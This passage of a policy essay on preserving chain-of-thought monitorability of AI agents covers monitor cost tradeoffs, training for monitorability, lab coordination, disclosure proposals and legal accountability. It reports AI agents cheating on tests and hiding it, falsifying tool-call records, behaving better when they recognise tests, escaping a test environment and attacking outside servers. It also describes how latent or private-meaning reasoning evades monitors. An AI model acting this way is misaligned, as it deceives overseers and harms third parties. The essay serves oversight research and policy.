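Although the cost and the score both fall by a fifth, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor misses nearly triples, from 10% to 28%.

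To compare this with the savings, suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month at $1 each, and the agent misbehaves in 100 of them. The new design saves $200,000 a month, but misbehavior goes undetected in 18 more tasks. On these figures, the design is worth adopting if each missed case costs less than about $11,000 on average. Missed cases would probably cost less than that for an agent that formats spreadsheets, but they might not for one that can change a hospital's records.

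The company could also try to recover the lost detection by adding a second monitor that reads only the agent's actions. Suppose this monitor costs 5 cents per task and wrongly flags 2% of the good tasks that the original monitor passes, which adds about 19,000 false alarms a month. If each false alarm costs $2 to review, the second monitor costs $88,000 a month. To restore detection to 0.90, it has to catch 18 of the 28 cases that the original monitor misses.

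The company could instead use the new design only for the 90% of tasks with the lowest stakes. If misbehaviour is equally common in all tasks, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Monthly saving | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old design | $0 | 10 | 50,000 |
| New design | $200,000 | 28 | 50,000 |
| New design with a second monitor | $112,000 | 10 | 69,000 |
| New design for low-stakes tasks only | $180,000 | 26, of which 1 is high-stakes | 50,000 |

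Adding the second monitor saves money if a missed case costs more than about $4,900. That threshold depends on how well the second monitor detects the cases the original misses, which are probably harder than average. If it caught only 9 of the 28, the old design would be the cheapest choice once a missed case cost more than about $12,400. A lab should therefore test a backup monitor on the cases the original missed, because its overall detection rate could be misleading.

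A lab could also ask the model about its behaviour after a task. OpenAI found that this helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's reply than when they saw only the reply. Asking only about flagged tasks would be cheap but would miss the 28 cases, which nobody flagged. Asking about every task would catch more, but if each follow-up cost 10% as much as the task, it would use up $80,000 of the savings.

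The agent's rate of misbehavior is the least certain number. If the agent misbehaved 10 times a month instead of 100, the new design would let through only about two more cases, and the break-even cost would rise to about $111,000 per case. The company has to estimate this rate partly from what its monitors catch, and a new design might also change it.

Averages also stop being useful when a single missed case could be catastrophic, such as an agent sabotaging its successor's safety tests. A minimum detection rate would suit such cases better, and no saving would justify going below it.

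### Training a model to be easier to monitor

A lab may also be able to recover some of the evidence through further training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposed rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar later used this reward to repair models that had become harder to monitor.

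For each prompt x, the model writes n different reasoning texts z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for text i with output oᵢ is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the output. Suppose the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other texts. The average is 0.35, and the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four texts, the reasoning would reveal nothing about it and the reward would be zero.

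The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar also penalise changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

In the test closest to the decision above, they first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which made it harder to monitor, and then trained it with the new reward. On a set of difficult science questions, the second round of training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On AIME maths problems, which weren't part of the training, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%.

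If the science result applied to the worked decision, detection would rise from 0.72 to about 0.82 and the saving would shrink from 20% to 16%. These figures are only an illustration, because Bakker and Anwar measured monitorability by having an AI model rate how complete and readable the reasoning was, not by testing how much misbehaviour a monitor caught.

One coding test measured detection on a model that had learned to cheat and hide it. Training with a penalty on private meanings raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. The same training without the penalty raised the share to 54.5%, but with false alarms on 20.1%. Multiplying the true positive and true negative rates gives a score of about 0.36 with the penalty and 0.44 without it. A lab that chose by this score alone would pick the model trained without the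 penalty, even though it solved only 20.7% of the problems properly, against 48.6% for the model trained with it.

Training also changed what the models did. The coding model cheated in 26.6% of cases, down from 86.3%. The drop is welcome, but it matters to an auditor who wants to study the original behaviour, because the method changes behaviour as well as revealing it.

The reward also has a theoretical limit. Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor can benefit from reading a model's reasoning only if the reasoning carries information about the output, but that this isn't sufficient. The reasoning might determine the style of the model's code, for example, without showing whether the code cheats. The monitor may also be unable to interpret the information.

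All these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would last through later training or apply to stronger agents whose monitorability declined naturally. The method also needs reasoning text. It might encourage a model with latent reasoning to write more, but it can't make the latent part readable.

### How the estimate can go wrong

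Simple proxies such as reasoning length can mislead a lab about whether a design makes monitoring harder. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports cases where shortening a model's reasoning did not make it harder to monitor. Ratings of how readable and complete the reasoning looks are more direct, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends them for tracking design decisions. But these ratings measure only how a model reasons by default, so they don't show whether monitoring would work on a model that is trying to hide something.

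Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, which leaves the monitor with fewer cases to catch. If the new design is better at recognising tests, the comparison will be unfair. A model with latent reasoning also might not write down its suspicion that it is being tested. Redwood Research suggests also using misbehaviour from real deployments and checking whether the reasoning showed the decision and the planning behind it. This avoids artificial tests, but it includes only the misbehaviour that someone noticed.

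A lab can overestimate how monitorable a design is by choosing the version with the highest score. Suppose it tests 20 versions that are all equally monitorable, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.09 too high. Retesting that version on new cases corrects this. The problem is more serious if the lab trains on the score or keeps adjusting the design until it passes, because the model may learn to satisfy the test's monitor without becoming easier to oversee. Keeping some tests away from the design team would help, especially if outsiders run them.

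Scale is the hardest problem, since a design that seems to have little effect on oversight in a small model may reduce it in a large one. OpenAI trained only one model of each size in its study, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the trend is uncertain. Astra's capability without chain-of-thought reasoning was also far higher than expected from earlier models.

A lab can therefore treat its prototype result as a forecast. Before each larger training run, it can write down how much oversight it expects to lose and how much loss would make it stop. Redwood Research points out that abandoning a design is easier early in research. Once a lab has used the design in its flagship model and customers depend on that model, even an accurate estimate may come too late to change the decision.

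## Disclosure and shared limits on opaque designs

A lab can accurately estimate how much a design will reduce oversight and still make a choice that harms other people, because it mostly weighs the consequences for itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how those agents reasoned. A lab that assesses a design privately can also overlook how rivals will respond.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a coordination problem. The case for shared limits runs roughly as follows:

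1. Readable reasoning benefits many people outside the lab.
2. A lab that adopts a more opaque design gains from it before anyone else does.
3. Rivals then copy the design to keep up.
4. Outsiders can't see which design a lab uses, so they can't reward a lab for holding back.
5. Labs acting alone will therefore give up too much monitorability.

### A simple model of the problem

Suppose five labs compete, and each one that adopts an opaque design causes $500 million a year in expected harm, from incidents that monitors miss or investigators can't explain. The lab bears $100 million of this itself. Its four rivals bear $50 million each, through lost public trust and stricter rules, and the public bears the remaining $200 million. The outcome depends on how much the design saves:

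| Yearly saving per lab | Result for a lab that adopts alone | Result for each lab if all five adopt | Result for society, per adopting lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$50 million | −$250 million | −$450 million |
| $200 million | +$100 million | −$100 million | −$300 million |
| $400 million | +$300 million | +$100 million | −$100 million |
| $600 million | +$500 million | +$300 million | +$100 million |

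If the design saved $50 million, no lab would adopt it, so the labs would not need an agreement. At $200 million, each lab would gain by adopting it regardless of what the others did, but all five would be worse off if they all adopted it. They would therefore have reason to agree on a limit, though each could gain by secretly breaking it. At $400 million, the labs would profit even if they all adopted the design, so only a law would protect the public. At $600 million, the benefits would exceed the harm.

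These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. They illustrate why Delaney and colleagues say the right kind of coordination depends on the "monitorability tax", their term for what a developer gives up to preserve monitorability compared with what society gains.

### Do the premises hold?

There is good evidence that readable reasoning benefits outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, has said that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. It would also have helped the agents that falsified records of their tool calls, because they could have planned an elaborate false account without writing the plan down. But outsiders benefit only if the lab gives someone access to the reasoning. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable,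 and secondarily to stop other developers from training on it.

It is less certain that an opaque design would give its adopter a large advantage. Kahn reported that recurrent depth can make models considerably more efficient, but most published results for latent reasoning come from small models. If the advantage is small at the frontier, labs would lose little by agreeing to a limit. But waiting to find out could make a limit harder to adopt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warned that once groups of agents communicate in vectors, companies would face a huge cost to return to agents that think in natural language.

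Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought other companies would probably discover OpenAI's technique soon, and that some might put efficiency ahead of monitorability. A rival could also adopt a similar design because it was mistaken about what the leader had done, which Pachocki said he wanted to prevent when he replied to the reports about Astra. On the other hand, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, though they can easily ask for this while continuing to compete. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

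Outsiders can't see which architecture a lab has chosen for a closed model. The public learned about Astra's reported looping from an anonymous source, and about its depth from a short statement by OpenAI's chief scientist. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, compared the resulting debate to arguing about a company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. Researchers can inspect open-weight models directly, so they could calculate the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 themselves.

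One objection to the whole argument is that labs will hold back anyway, because a system nobody can monitor is an unreliable product. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, expects monitorability and control to constrain responsible developers quite soon. In the model above, this unreliability would raise the lab's own share of the harm. If that share exceeded the saving, the coordination problem would disappear.

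Market pressure probably works for failures that customers notice, such as an agent that keeps deleting the wrong files. It works less well for rare or hidden ones. In the previous section's worked decision, the cheaper design let through 18 more cases of misbehaviour per million tasks, and few customers would detect that difference. People who aren't customers can't switch to another provider. OpenAI also released Astra widely despite its reduced monitorability, although OpenAI judged the model better aligned and monitored all its external tool use.

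The case for shared limits is therefore strongest for closed models when an opaque design saves a moderate amount and its harm is rare or hidden, or falls on other people.

### What developers have promised

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of January 2026, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is a separate document from the 2025 position paper, whose full title is longer. The brief recommends four norms for the industry:

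- Develop and publish monitorability evaluations, and report the results in model cards where appropriate.
- All else equal, avoid training reasoning text to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial computation, until interpretability methods provide similar insight.
- Use monitorability scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architectures.

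The phrase "all else equal" considerably weakens the norm on architecture, because developers consider opaque designs when they expect them to be cheaper or more capable. The brief also gives a firmer example, in which a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It doesn't give a threshold for either effect.

It also doesn't recommend publishing raw reasoning, since developers might then feel pressure to tidy it up for readers. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the reasoning from the public, but it doesn't apply to auditors who read the reasoning in confidence and whose reactions are never used in training.

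OpenAI calls preserving CoT monitorability a core goal of its research. Its system card for Astra goes further, saying that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. The card doesn't state the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the next model had crossed it, and OpenAI could set the limit after seeing that model's results. Outsiders could check a more specific promise, for example that a monitor will catch at least 90% of sabotage attempts on a test held by an independent body.

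Tomek Korbak, who works on monitorability at OpenAI, wrote that he would love the labs to make a broader commitment to prevent the training of a frontier-scale recurrent model, or one that is unmonitorable for another reason. He wrote that it would be one of the darkest days of the current AI era if a leading lab trained such a model. He didn't count Astra as one.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have made more general promises to the US government. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes their Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan from September built around independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal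 team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the five dated pledges mentions architecture, though a company could ask its auditor to cover it. Neither these pledges nor the Forum's brief commits Anthropic, Google or Meta to a specific limit on opaque designs, and no Chinese developer signed the White House plan.

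A shared limit would also need someone to maintain its definitions and tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers and investment firms. Such a body could be well suited to maintaining a common measure of depth.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

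A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies disclose much more about their architectures. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models that a company uses only internally. If the proposal excluded internal models, a company could develop an opaque design for a long time before outsiders had any evidence about it.

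Companies would first work with outside evaluators on verified reports of opaque serial depth. Each report would ideally give the largest depth among the company's models in significant use and the depth of the models its staff widely use. The company would publish its method and apply it to open-weight models for comparison. A useful report could be as short as "our deepest model is twice as deep as DeepSeek-V4-Pro".

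Ideally, the reports should also state whether agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors, or receive parts of one another's KV caches. A report that gives only depth could miss cache sharing, which can create a hidden channel while adding little depth.

Redwood Research says evaluators could interview employees instead of examining the architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false statements to them. This would be cheap and would protect trade secrets, but few employees may know the whole design. An evaluator could get stronger evidence by running a depth calculator on the company's own computers and taking away only the result.

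Under the proposal, companies would also publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check the company's descriptions, run their own experiments and report to the public, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. They might do this every six months, and again whenever a new method greatly increased the depth of a near-frontier model.

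Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies such architectures, which test results would show that one is still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also publish any changes to the policy and disclose how much it is investing in these architectures, for example as a rough share of its research computing and staff.

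A disclosure requirement doesn't limit what a company may build, so a company could train a very opaque model and still comply by reporting it. That makes the proposal easier to accept. A shared limit would also need disclosure, because labs won't keep to an agreement for long if they can't tell whether their rivals are keeping to it.

### Should readable reasoning be a fixed line?

After the reports about Astra, OpenAI staff disagreed publicly about whether labs should treat abandoning readable reasoning as a line they must not cross. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that readable reasoning was too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and that any strategy built on it would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break a useful method early, without a long-term replacement. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle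 technique was itself unsound. Shavit disagreed, citing a body of research, much of it by OpenAI, on measuring how far the technique can be trusted.

Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, wanted labs to preserve monitorability, whatever its source. Roon predicted that monitors based on interpretability would be competitive with CoT monitors within a year, and said this wasn't the position of OpenAI's alignment staff. Greenblatt didn't expect strong, working interpretability that soon. He thought tools that read a model's internals might overtake CoT monitors within a year, but only if the reasoning text lost nearly all its value.

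Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagreed with roon. He called CoT the best current tool for both safety and interpretability, and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. He was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but he was worried about a gradual increase to a large number of loops.

The evidence so far favours Shavit, Nanda and Greenblatt on replacement. Natural language autoencoders have revealed motives that models didn't write down, but they also invent details. Some white-box tools in *AuditBench* gave investigators useful clues but didn't help them succeed. Achiam has a good point about relying too heavily on the text, since limiting architecture wouldn't stop better pretraining from increasing what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

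An absolute ban on high depth would also prohibit some designs that people can monitor. DiffusionGemma has high depth under Redwood's rule, but Engels and colleagues could read most of its vectors. A presumption against high depth would handle such cases better. Labs would avoid designs above an agreed depth unless outside tests showed that overseers could still detect and explain misbehaviour about as well as before. The Forum's brief takes a similar position, preferring written reasoning only until interpretability offers "similar levels of insight", though it doesn't define that phrase.

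### Obstacles to an agreement

Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, and argues that the public interest justifies this. Rivals would learn little about how a model works from its depth alone. But if the disclosed figure suddenly rose from twice the depth of a public model to a thousand times, they would infer that someone had made latent reasoning work at scale, which could be the most valuable thing for them to know.

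Achiam raised a similar concern about news reports on frontier methods. In his view, publishing such methods helps the most advanced capabilities spread, so only an extraordinary public interest can justify it. One compromise would be to give an auditor exact figures immediately and publish only a broad range, such as "less than three times GPT-4". The auditor would need permission to warn the public if a model went above the agreed range.

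Antitrust law is another obstacle. If several labs promised one another not to use a cheaper design, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to restrict competition, even if their motive was safety. Disclosure rules would probably carry less risk than a joint ban, because each lab could still choose its own design. Labs could also announce limits independently, but then none could count on the others. A legal requirement would largely avoid the antitrust problem, and Delaney and colleagues include domestic rules and international agreements among their options.

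Outsiders can inspect open-weight models, unlike closed ones, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A developer that hadn't joined an agreement could release a very opaque model for anyone to use. Users can also change a model that complied when released. Geiping and colleagues, for instance, carried hidden state from one token to the next in their looped model without retraining it. A limit on developers would therefore need matching rules for companies that run open models in sensitive settings.

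Delaney and colleagues recommend preparing for failure as well as trying to prevent it. They want governments to build ways to verify compliance before they need them, and outside researchers to develop monitoring and control methods for the next generation of architectures.

### Accountability in court

In their November article for Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability must not make AI systems harder to scrutinise. They describe incidents involving Anthropic's and Google's systems as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses. In cases like these, the legal consequences may depend on what caused the behaviour and what the developer knew.

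The agents' motives have no settled legal status, since the law punishes people and companies. But those motives can help show whether a developer gave bad instructions, ignored a known tendency or faced something it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing the agents themselves to obey human laws. Many laws treat accidents differently from deliberate acts, so checking whether an agent obeys them could require knowing why it acted.

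One objection is that courts can't read human minds either. Just Security explains that prosecutors can prove a defendant's mental state with circumstantial evidence. In some cases they can rely on wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts that made the conduct unlawful. A company that adopted an opaque design to save money wouldn't normally fit that description, but one that did so to avoid creating evidence might come closer.

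Circumstantial evidence is also less reliable for AI agents than for humans, because people have much less experience inferring AI agents' motives. A court that saw only what the Hugging Face agents downloaded, and not their reasoning, would probably have misjudged what most of them were trying to do.

Missing evidence causes a different problem in civil cases. *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* (Charles, 2026) points out that an injured person generally has to connect the harm to a defendant's failure to take reasonable care. When several automated systems contribute to a decision, nobody may have recorded evidence of that connection. If the injured person loses the case as a result, the developer has in effect saved money by using a design that leaves less evidence. This saving adds to the private advantage of opaque designs, which makes the coordination problem worse.

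Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring a developer to prove that it took reasonable care whenever its design choice removed the relevant evidence. Liability could encourage developers to keep reasoning readable without prescribing an architecture. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also argues that liability is a promising way to control rogue agents, but that the law needs to change first.

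### What current rules require

The EU requires more disclosure about architecture than California does, but mostly to regulators. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation. It isn't clear how much detail a provider has to give, and "transformer" would accurately describe both an ordinary model and a looped one.

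Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. As Constantin describes it, the report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators. It must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model reasoned in vectors, those samples could be complete and still show nothing about how it reached its answers.

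California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't list architecture among the things they must disclose, so it doesn't specifically require them to tell the public how deep a model is or whether its agents communicate in vectors. It also lets them redact trade secrets.
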